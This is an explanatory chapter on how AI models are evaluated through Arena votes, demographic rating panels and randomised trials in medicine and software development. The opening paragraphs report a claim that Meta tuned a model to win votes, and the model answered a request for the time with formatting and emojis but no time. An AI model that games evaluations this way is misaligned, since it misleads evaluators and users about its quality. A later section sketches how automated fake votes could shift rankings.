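Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data and so competes with volunteer voting, believes Meta tuned the Arena version of its model to win votes. It reports that when someone asked this version for the time, the model replied with bulleted options, bold text and emojis but did not give the time. Surge AI also checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two careful raters would disagree about the same answers, many of which may have been equally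 good.

Arena has since tightened its rules. A company that wants a public score for a model before its official release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the score if the released model differs.

That rule stops a company from swapping models, but the company can still build every model to please voters, for instance with heavy formatting or with the long answers that RSI Arena's visitors tended to prefer.

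In August 2024 LMSYS (2024) introduced "style control", which estimates how models would rank if their answers had the same style. It measures an answer's length and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and list items. The method adds these to the model that predicts the votes:

predicted lead of A = RA - RB + w × (style of A - style of B)

RA and RB are the ratings, and w is the number of rating points that a unit of style is worth to voters. In practice, each of the four features has its own w. A program searches for the ratings and weights that together make the recorded votes most probable. It can separate ratings from weights because style varies from one answer to the next. If A usually writes more than B but sometimes writes less, and does worse when it does, the program attributes some of A's success to length.

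For example, suppose A wins 64% of its comparisons with B, a lead of 100 points. If votes across the site show that the extra length of A's answers accounts for 60 of those points, its lead falls to 40, and we would expect A to win 56% of comparisons in which both answers are equally long.

Style control adjusts only for features that someone has counted, such as headers and bullet points, so a warm tone, a compliment or an air of confidence can still win votes. It can also overcorrect. Some answers are longer because they contain more of what the person needed, such as the symptoms that mean a feverish child should go to hospital, and the regression can't separate useful length from padding. Arena noticed that style affected votes differently on its ranking of search tools, so it returned to uncorrected ratings there while it studied the difference.

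Arena considers a preference for style partly justified, since clear formatting helps people understand an answer. It is more concerned that polish hides mistakes, and adjusting for headers cannot correct for mistakes that voters never noticed. It has therefore built a separate factuality ranking, which extracts individual claims from answers and checks whether they are correct.

In July 2026, Arena launched a service that ranks models using reward models trained on millions of its users' preferences, according to its *Product Changelog*. If voters have a bias toward padded answers, these rankings will also favor padded answers unless someone corrects for the bias.

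### How few votes it takes

A voter can also try to manipulate a ranking. They would have to recognise an anonymous model, then vote for or against it regardless of what it wrote. The simplest way to recognise a model is to ask its name, so Arena discards conversations in which people try to find out. In July 2025 it said these accounted for less than 4% of all votes. Voters can also recognise a model by its writing style, which is harder to filter. Since September 2025 Arena has removed votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal, but its changelog gives no count.

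A few dishonest votes change a model's rating more when it has fewer honest ones. For a model that wins about half the time, one extra loss lowers the rating by roughly 347 points divided by its number of votes. In the autumn 2026 table, the leader had 1,526 points from 4,273 votes, and the second model had 1,522 points. About 50 extra losses would have erased that lead. It would have taken almost 1,000 extra losses to lower a model with 84,375 votes by the same 4 points.

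Someone who wanted to cast 50 votes against a particular model would need far more than 50 visits, because Arena chooses which two models to show. If 100 models were in rotation and appeared equally often, the target would appear in 1 comparison out of 50, so 50 votes against it would take about 2,500 comparisons. That would be tedious for one person but easy for a program that could pose as many different people.

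A few dozen honest voters who strongly favor one model can also change which new model ranks first if they happen to visit in the same week. Arena's rank spread already allows for this, since it put both leaders anywhere from first to third, but announcements usually give the rank without the spread.

### Whether one ranking fits every voter

A ranking could be a poor guide for an individual even if every vote were counted correctly. To test this, Gârbacea and colleagues made a separate ranking from the votes of each of 115 frequent voters and compared it with the ranking from everyone's votes. They did this with both the Elo method, which adjusts the ratings after each vote, and the Bradley-Terry method.

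The average correlation between a voter's own ranking and the overall ranking was 0.43 with Elo ratings but only 0.04 with Bradley-Terry ratings. With Bradley-Terry, 57% of voters had a correlation below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is "actively misleading" for choosing a model and that people need personalised rankings.

The trouble is that 59 votes say very little about 20 models. Each vote involves two models, so a typical voter judged each model about six times. By the formula above, a rating from six votes has a standard error of about 142 points. Suppose every voter had exactly the same taste, and the models' true ratings had a standard deviation of 100 points. The expected correlation between one voter's ratings and the true ones would then be:

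correlation = 100/√(100² + 142²) = 0.58

For someone with only 25 votes, it would be 0.42. The real values would be somewhat lower, because the formula treats the opponents' ratings as known. An average of 0.43 is therefore about what we would expect from 115 people who agreed about everything.

The Bradley-Terry figure is too low for this kind of noise to explain. Differences in taste don't explain it well either, because both methods used the same votes. If voters' preferences were unrelated to the overall ranking, the Elo ratings would have shown no correlation. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Elo smooths each person's ratings towards the general view, but a voter's Elo ratings start out equal and change only with that voter's own votes, so other people's votes can't affect them.

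A more likely cause is that Bradley-Terry ratings break down when votes are scarce. If a model wins all of its few comparisons, no finite rating fits best, because a higher one always fits slightly better. Singh and colleagues warned that Arena itself could have this problem if it retired too many models. With six comparisons per model, the problem must be common.

Two checks could separate taste from noise. The first splits each person's votes at random into two halves and ranks the models from each half. If people have stable personal tastes, the two rankings should agree with each other better than either agrees with a ranking from the same number of other people's votes. The second simulates voters who all share the overall preferences, has them vote on the same pairs of models, and measures how low the correlations fall. The main analysis in *Personalized Benchmarking* includes neither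 check. It gives a margin of error for the average correlation and tests whether that average differs from zero, which shows how precisely the average is known but not what caused it.

The study could also have included an analysis of the heaviest voters. Someone with 380 votes judged each model about 38 times, so under the same assumptions their ratings should correlate at 0.87 with the overall ratings. If heavy voters still disagreed with the general ranking, that would be good evidence of personal taste.

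Gârbacea and colleagues do report one result that noise alone wouldn't produce. They trained neural networks to predict a voter's ratings of the models from the topics and writing style of that person's prompts. For 18 voters left out of the training, the networks' errors were 35% smaller for Elo ratings and 12% smaller for Bradley-Terry ratings than the errors from predicting the average ratings for everyone. But the researchers chose each network's design by how well it did on those same 18 people, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be for new voters.

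People very probably differ in which models they prefer, since a programmer and a novelist want different things, but there are too few votes here to measure how much. The dataset also comes from Arena's early days, when models differed widely in quality. When ten models are nearly equal in quality, as in November 2026, even modest differences in taste could determine which one suits a particular person.

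## Feedback studies that sample people by age, background and country

People choose whether to vote on Arena, so its voters' ratings may not match those of the wider public. Researchers can instead recruit a sample of raters that resembles a population and check whether different groups prefer different models.

### Rankings by age, ethnicity and politics

Petrova and colleagues designed their HUMAINE study to sample people from different backgrounds. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain from 22 groups: six by age, eight by ethnicity and eight by political allegiance. A person could belong to one group of each kind. Participants compared 28 models on five questions after conversations with a median of six turns.

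Every message went to both models, which makes the comparison fairer but can make the conversation odd. For example, if only one model asks how much a feverish child is drinking, the other also receives the parent's answer.

To turn the votes into rankings, Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry method to allow for ties and for differences between groups:

lead of A = (rating of A - rating of B) + (group adjustment for A - group adjustment for B)

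P(A wins) = e^lead/(e^lead + e^-lead + t)

P(tie) = t/(e^lead + e^-lead + t)

The group adjustments depend on the rater's age, ethnicity and politics, and the fitting program keeps them small unless the votes support larger ones. The constant t is higher for questions where people often choose a tie. The researchers then weighted the adjustments by each group's share of the census population.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, came first overall. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. A British firm that chose Magistral Medium for retired customers because young adults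 ranked it highly could have overlooked nine models that those customers liked better.

Some of this movement in rank is due to chance. Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or about 130 to 190 per model. By the formula for Arena ratings, using only one group's votes would give each rating a standard error of 25 to 30 points, enough to change a model's rank when ratings are close. But the groups were similar in size, so chance is unlikely to explain why ranks moved about twice as far with age as with ethnicity or politics.

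### Small differences that change a ranking

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a June 2026 update covering 51 models, reports that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge models. It also reports that DeepSeek's models rank three to four places higher in the United States than in Britain, and that the reverse is true of Claude Opus models.

Age can affect which model a group prefers and still explain little of the variation in individual votes. Suppose there are equal numbers of younger and older adults, and 54% of the younger group but only 46% of the older group prefer model A to model B. Model A then wins among younger adults and model B wins among older adults. But 46% of each group votes against its majority, so age explains only 0.04²/0.25, or about 0.6%, of the variation in votes.

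The 1% figure describes only how well a person's group predicts how much they write in optional comments. Prolific separately sorted votes by how people reached them, for instance by whether the winner was better on every question or only on some, and found that these styles of judging were almost unrelated to demographics. Neither result directly measures which model someone prefers.

All three researchers behind HUMAINE work for Prolific, which sells access to panels like the one HUMAINE used, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that volunteer votes miss important differences between people. It published the ratings, which lets others check the rankings, but not the conversations.

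Developers have since replaced the 2025 models in the original study, but Prolific keeps adding new ones to the HUMAINE leaderboard. *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026) reports that more than 2,000 people tested OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models within a day of their release in July, so a sampled panel can be almost as quick as a voting website. The models scored well on coding and security benchmarks but ranked 27th, 36th and 38th of 54 on HUMAINE, behind several older OpenAI models. Most participants never asked for what the new models did best, because fewer than 3% of HUMAINE conversations involved technical assistance.

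### Ties on trust and safety

Participants called a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% on the overall winner. With so many ties, a lead produces few extra wins. In this example, model A has the same small lead over model B on both questions (0.2 in the formula above):

| Question | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall winner | 54% | 10% | 36% |
| Trust, ethics and safety | 21% | 65% | 14% |

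Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become about equally safe, or that people can't judge safety well from an ordinary conversation. Someone who chats with two models about football learns little about how either would answer a person who wants to stop taking their medication. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9% of conversations, but a participant without medical training may not be able to tell which of two replies about a fever gives better advice.

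The form offered only "A", "B" or "tie", so a tie could mean that both models were safe, that both were unsafe, that safety never came up, or that the participant couldn't tell. Separate buttons for the last two would help. Petrova and colleagues recommend scenarios that deliberately raise safety questions.

Even when participants picked a winner on trust, their votes may partly reflect their overall opinion of the model. Prolific found that a single factor accounted for 65% of the variation in answers to the five questions, which suggests that participants who liked a model tended to rate it higher on every question.

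Press coverage left out these limits. VentureBeat's *Gemini 3 Pro scores 69% trust in blinded testing* reported that the model's "trust score" had risen to 69%, from 16% for its predecessor. These percentages measure how often each model ranked first on trust across demographic groups, not the share of people who trusted it. A model can rank first in most groups with only slightly more votes than its rivals, and Bhatia advises giving little weight to gaps on this question because most match-ups are close to even.

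### Raters from more countries

HUMAINE's rankings cover two wealthy English-speaking countries. An older study, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and had them talk to 21 models in late 2023. Each participant held up to six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on their values and two on a controversial subject. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale from "terrible" to "perfect".

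Rankings changed with where participants were from and what they talked about. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects but poorly when people could talk about anything. The models are old, and the shifts in rank are partly due to small samples. Everyone also took part in English, which excludes many of the people whose views might differ most.

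A representative panel can still give misleading feedback if its members never see the answers they would prefer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested this for Meta in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, using nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday requests in their own languages and chose among four answers. The researchers had prepared three to express different values, for example by offering a grieving person religious or secular comfort, and the fourth was a standard answer from Meta's Llama model.

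People in every country differed widely in the values they preferred. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models, whose English answers nearly all leaned towards secular values and individual freedom. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range or further in that direction. When a model wrote four answers to the same request, often none was traditional. If every answer is secular, a grieving person who wants religious comfort can't vote for an answer that offers it.

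To fix this, the researchers asked one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values", instead of generating the four separately. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from an average of 15% to 60%.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. Because the answers were meant to reflect different values, the dataset is better for studying disagreement than for estimating how often people disagree in ordinary use.

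Votes from Arena also suggest that a model's ranking depends on the language voters use. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) reports that five of Arena's top models ranked an average of 5 to 14 places away from their global positions when the researchers counted only votes from a single language family. Grok 4 fell to 52nd among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. Rankings for less common languages are based on fewer votes, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

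Recruiting people remains difficult in many places, so for *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in an existing survey of people's values. Language models turned their answers into about 500,000 invented requests, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. These preferences are predictions, since the respondents never saw the replies. The researchers trained models on the data for five countries, but Prolific had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe to check the results there. In India, Brazil and Japan, 176 people judged which answers were typical of their country's values, rather than which they preferred themselves.

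### Disagreement about what is safe

For *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people in the United States rated the same 350 conversations, in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers discarded the ratings of 19 careless participants, which left 104 ratings of each conversation. In-house safety experts also rated the conversations.

The experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of the conversations. In 30%, only the experts saw a safety problem, and in 4%, only the majority did. A developer who relied on the majority would have passed many conversations that its own experts considered unsafe. But the experts also write the company's guidelines, which cover matters the public may not consider dangerous, such as promoting brands.

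Cultural background also accounts for some of the disagreement between raters. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both raters' demographics and where they came from. In six of the eight, cultural background helped to predict safety ratings even after the researchers controlled for demographics such as age and gender. They estimate that raters chosen without regard to culture would label about 10% of the items safe even though people from at least one cultural background would consider them unsafe. But cultural background explained only about 5% of the differences between raters, so people from the same culture still disagreed a great deal.

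Testing in English can also overstate agreement. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, Korean raters' agreement was above 0.9 for English prompts but about 0.5 for Korean ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### What a better sample cannot fix

A sample matched to the population on a few traits can still differ from it on others. For *Chain of Alignment* (2024), researchers recruited Americans through Prolific to match the population by age, gender and political party. The sample was still 69% White, compared with 58% of adults, and only 1% had no schooling beyond middle school, compared with 10% of adults. Participants were also more optimistic about AI than the public. HUMAINE's reweighting covers age, ethnicity and politics, so it can't correct for differences in education or optimism about AI.

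Panel members may also become practised judges. HUMAINE let people take part once for each group they belonged to, and again in later rounds with new pairs of models. By June 2026, about one rater in ten had made at least five comparisons. Participants were also paid and had to think of something to ask, so they were probably less likely than ordinary users to bring tasks such as editing an email. In the original HUMAINE study, people sought information in 71.5% of conversations, compared with 24% in a study of ChatGPT use, although the two studies define the category differently.

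Some panel members use AI to write their answers. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave 250 Americans a survey about drones in July and August 2025. They recorded keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs to identify people who had probably used AI to write at least one answer. The share ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

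The researchers had no way to confirm who had used AI, or whether someone had used it to write an answer or only to correct the grammar. The groups were also small. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific members not to use AI, they found no suspected cases, but by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. On Mechanical Turk they disabled copying and pasting instead, and the quality of the answers fell.

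Researchers may miss many AI-written answers from crowd workers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers reported seeing some that AI had written. The other 56 may have received none, or may not have noticed them.

This evidence concerns written answers, whereas HUMAINE's rankings depend on clicks. A participant could have a language model write their messages and still judge the AI systems honestly, although the conversation would be less like their own. A browser agent, a program that operates websites, could do the whole task, but Xu and Malkin found no participants using one in 2025. HUMAINE's automated screening looked for low effort, such as one-word messages, so fluent AI-written messages could pass it.

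### Whether to average disagreement away

A developer with one default chatbot has to combine people's preferences somehow, and an average counts every vote. To test this approach, Kirk and colleagues had random samples of Americans choose one model for everyone by average rating. Samples of 100 generally chose better-liked models than samples of 10. Compared with a representative sample of 100, a sample of 100 White participants made a choice that was better on average for the whole population but worse for people who weren't White, a loss that the average alone would not have shown.

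Kirk and colleagues also note that no model won a majority. When the most popular model appeared with three random others, Americans chose it 45% of the time. This is weaker evidence against a single default model than it seems, because the vote was split four ways. If the three rivals were equally strong, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that the most popular model would beat each of them 71% of the time one-on-one.

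Aroyo and colleagues argue that differences between raters can be useful information rather than bias to remove. Suppose one group makes up a fifth of the raters, and 70% of that group considers an answer unsafe, compared with 25% of the other raters. Overall, 34% of raters consider the answer unsafe, so a majority vote labels it safe. Reporting the results by group would show that most of the smaller group disagrees with that label.

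Dividing raters into small groups can also produce false alarms. DICES planned for 12 groups of about ten raters. If every rater had the same 30% chance of calling an answer unsafe, then about 44% of the time at least one group would have six or more of its ten raters call it unsafe. Statistical models that share information between groups reduce this problem, but they don't help much with very small groups. For example, HUMAINE had only 26 comparisons from Black supporters of Reform UK, a British political party.

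The third option is to let users choose, or to adapt the chatbot to each person. Zhang and colleagues provide the best argument for this, since they found wide differences within every country, which national versions of a chatbot would miss. But learning someone's tastes takes data, and few users would make as many comparisons as the median participant did in Community Alignment (67) or PRISM (19).

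Kirk and colleagues warn that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests or with other people's. A parent may reasonably choose a warmer chatbot, but the safe dose of a child's medicine doesn't depend on the parent's preferences.

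## Randomised trials of people using AI systems

A rating shows which chatbot someone prefers, but not whether they would have managed just as well without one. Researchers can find out with a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to use an AI system or do without it. The two groups should be alike on average in every other way, so the difference between their average results measures the effect of using the system.

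### Ten medical scenarios

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about an illness. Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the best action for each. The options were to stay at home, make a routine appointment with a GP (family doctor), get urgent primary care, go to a hospital emergency department or call an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each set of symptoms.

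Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific and paid them £2.25 each. Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios. In one, the patient is a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose a course of action and name every condition they considered relevant. The researchers counted a participant's list of conditions as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list.

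The trial randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high as theirs. If a third of the chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

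No group of chatbot users chose the right course of action more than 44.2% of the time, and chance could explain the differences from the control group. Every group did better than the 20% expected from guessing.

In a public summary, Bean and colleagues wrote that "people are better off not using chatbots". That fairly describes the results for naming conditions, but the groups did about equally well at deciding where to seek care, which probably matters more to a patient's health. The models were also less accurate on this second question. On their own they chose correctly in only 56.3% of cases, so someone who gave a chatbot every detail and always followed its advice would still have been wrong almost half the time.

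### Where the correct answers were lost

The researchers searched the conversations for relevant conditions, so we can see roughly where the correct answers disappeared:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation | Participants named one in their final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
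| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

With GPT-4o, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points because the right condition never came up in the conversation. It fell by at least another 31 points between the conversation and the final answer. The second figure is a minimum because it assumes that every correct answer came from the chatbot.

To find the causes, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One participant given the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

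Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in their scenario came from bleeding on the brain. One added that the headache had started suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly told them to seek emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. The statistics blog StatsChat (2026) answers the objection that it is unfair to blame a chatbot for lacking information by pointing out that a stiff neck, which both people had mentioned, is itself a sign of something very serious. A doctor would also have asked how the headache began.

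Questioning patients is a large part of diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis that doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's own account agreed with their final diagnosis. The paper calls the difference between what patients say and the prepared cases in medical benchmarks the "preformulation gap".

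Participants also had trouble using the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions participants named in their final answers, 38.7% were on the list, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the answers they could get. One trusted the advice because the AI "seemed pretty confident". The chatbots also made mistakes. In one conversation, a chatbot recommended an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number to someone in the UK.

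Participants' opinions didn't reveal these problems. People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, even though their decisions had been no better.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the results. They picked 236 medical exam questions from MedQA that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios. In 56 of 60 comparisons, the model scored higher on these questions than its users did in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. A model's exam score for a scenario was also a poor predictor of how well its users did in that scenario.

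That weak relationship is partly due to the small number of questions. Only six concerned tinnitus and ten concerned bleeding on the brain, so a single lucky answer could shift a score by 10 points or more. Three models are also too few to test Moritz Hardt's narrower claim that benchmarks can rank models correctly.

The exam questions also differed from the scenarios, which could explain some of the mismatch. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) avoided this problem by testing models alone and with users on the same 396 questions from the MMLU benchmark. In the user tests, people had to find the answers by talking to one of two models. A model's accuracy on its own still failed to predict how accurate people were when using it, which suggests that conversation itself changes the result.

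Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play all the simulated patients. They gave it each scenario, told it to use simple language and not to invent symptoms, and ran 300 conversations. Like the simulated customers in τ-bench, these patients were easier to serve than people. They named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right course of action in 57.3%.

The simulated patients were also far more uniform than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. Their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. With GPT-4o as the chatbot, if simulated patients did 30 points better on one scenario than another, people did only about 10 points better. For naming conditions, the two groups' results had no detectable relationship, though with only ten scenarios a weak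 one could have gone unnoticed.

Simulated users may improve if researchers train them on real conversations. When Chang and colleagues did so with part of their data, the correlation between simulated and human results on new questions rose by more than 20 points.

### Acted symptoms and older models

The participants in Bean and colleagues' trial weren't ill. They acted out written scenarios, which the researchers used to avoid putting anyone at risk. Someone with gallstones knows where it hurts without consulting a description, but may also be frightened or in too much pain to type. Acting could therefore have made the task either harder or easier than it would be for a real patient.

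Asking people to name conditions may also have exaggerated the harm from chatbots. Patients can make the right decision without a diagnosis, as when a parent takes a breathless child to hospital without knowing the cause. Health websites often organise their pages by condition, which may have given the control group an advantage on this question. When tested alone, the models were told to list every relevant condition and needed only one match, so a long list had a better chance of success than the two or three suggestions in a typical conversation.

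The course of action is a better basis for comparison because everyone had to choose exactly one. GPT-4o scored 64.7% on this measure alone, and its users scored at most 44.2%. That gap is large, though much smaller than the one for conditions.

All three models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. But in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a GP who worked on the trial says studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. One of these may be a 2026 study cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Because that study used written cases, it shows that a newer system can still give bad advice but doesn't show whether people still struggle to use good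 advice.

*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a registered trial with 6,360 participants, was a closer repeat of the British study and finished in July 2025. According to its entry in the trial directory Veeva, it compared people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine. Its results should show whether the British findings hold for another model and health system.

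### Better instructions for the same model

Developers may be able to reduce these losses without a stronger model. Google researchers tested this in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) with people who wanted to prepare for their own medical appointments. Everyone used Gemini 2.5 Flash in the Google Health app. One group had a chatbot with minimal instructions, and the others had versions that first asked about symptoms and medical history, then explained what to expect and helped draw up questions for the doctor.

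After the conversation, 73.8% of people who used the structured versions felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plain chatbot. Doctors who didn't know the study's design reviewed 272 completed conversations. They rated the preparation as comprehensive in 67.2% of the structured conversations and 50.6% of the plain ones.

Every participant used AI, so the trial can't show whether either chatbot was better than a notepad. The doctors graded the steps that the structured versions were instructed to follow, which gave those versions an advantage. Only 802 of the 5,960 people who entered the trial had a conversation that the researchers could analyse, and the 14-day follow-up covered 95 conversations.

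Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between the doctors' ratings and the participants' ratings. They tested for correlations stronger than 0.30, so a weak one may exist. Even so, a developer couldn't safely substitute patients' satisfaction for medical review, or medical review for patients' satisfaction.

### Developers who felt faster

People can misjudge an AI tool's effect even after many hours of using it on work they know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The participants were 16 software developers with an average of five years' experience on the large open-source projects they were working on.

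The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR measured:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed/average time without AI) - 1

The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, after adjustment for task difficulty. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

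The developers could estimate time reasonably well in general: their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. But to judge how much time AI had saved them, they had to guess how long the same task would have taken without it. A survey that asks users whether a chatbot helped them requires the same kind of guess.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which would be a benefit that a measure of time leaves out.

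The study had only 16 developers, and its margin of error runs from a 2% to a 39% slowdown. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to unfamiliar code or small new projects, where AI could save a lot of time.

### Newer coding tools

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, including AI agents. METR (2026) reported the results in February 2026:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Margin of error |
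|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 of the same developers | -18% | -38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | -4% | -15% to +9% |

METR thinks developers probably gained more than the trial measured, because many no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20. The trial therefore left out many of the tasks where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from taking part. Developers also found it hard to record their time when they did something else while an agent worked.

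*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated a time saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. Their expectations were therefore some guide to where AI would help, though not to how much.

Other methods suggest larger gains. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Respondents gave lower estimates for the change in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. METR asked about value separately because people may use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as building an elaborate chart of their data.

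METR doubts the highest estimates. Seven people each gave at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater gain in value. METR could examine the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually enthusiastic.

Epoch AI instead examined the output of people working on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models made those time estimates, and a large amount of code isn't necessarily valuable. But the evidence as a whole makes it likely that current tools save developers time, so the 19% slowdown should not be used to describe them. The first trial's finding that people misjudge their own time savings is more likely to hold, because even with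 better tools, people can't see how the same task would have gone without them.

### An AI check in Kenyan clinics

The most demanding trial measured patient outcomes at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers with three years of training see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads an officer's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. According to Michigan Public (2026), the tool used GPT-4o.

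An earlier study by Penda Health and OpenAI, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Devex reports that diagnostic errors fell by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. Fewer errors should help patients, but the effect on their health could be small because many illnesses clear up whatever the treatment.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The trial ran between April and July 2025 and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

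Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the AI group by about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The adjustment could reverse the direction because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. Officers with AI saw 1,088 of the 1,489 patients at one clinic and only 90 of 675 at another. Plausible effects ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more, so the trial found no clear benefit but did not rule out a modest one.

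The officers' written work did improve. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts approved of the recorded treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with AI, and the results for diagnoses and notes were similar. But the trial found no difference in how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or in how satisfied patients were. Whether the AI appeared to help therefore depended on whether an evaluator looked at the notes or at patient satisfaction.

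As in the British trial, good advice often did not change what people did. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

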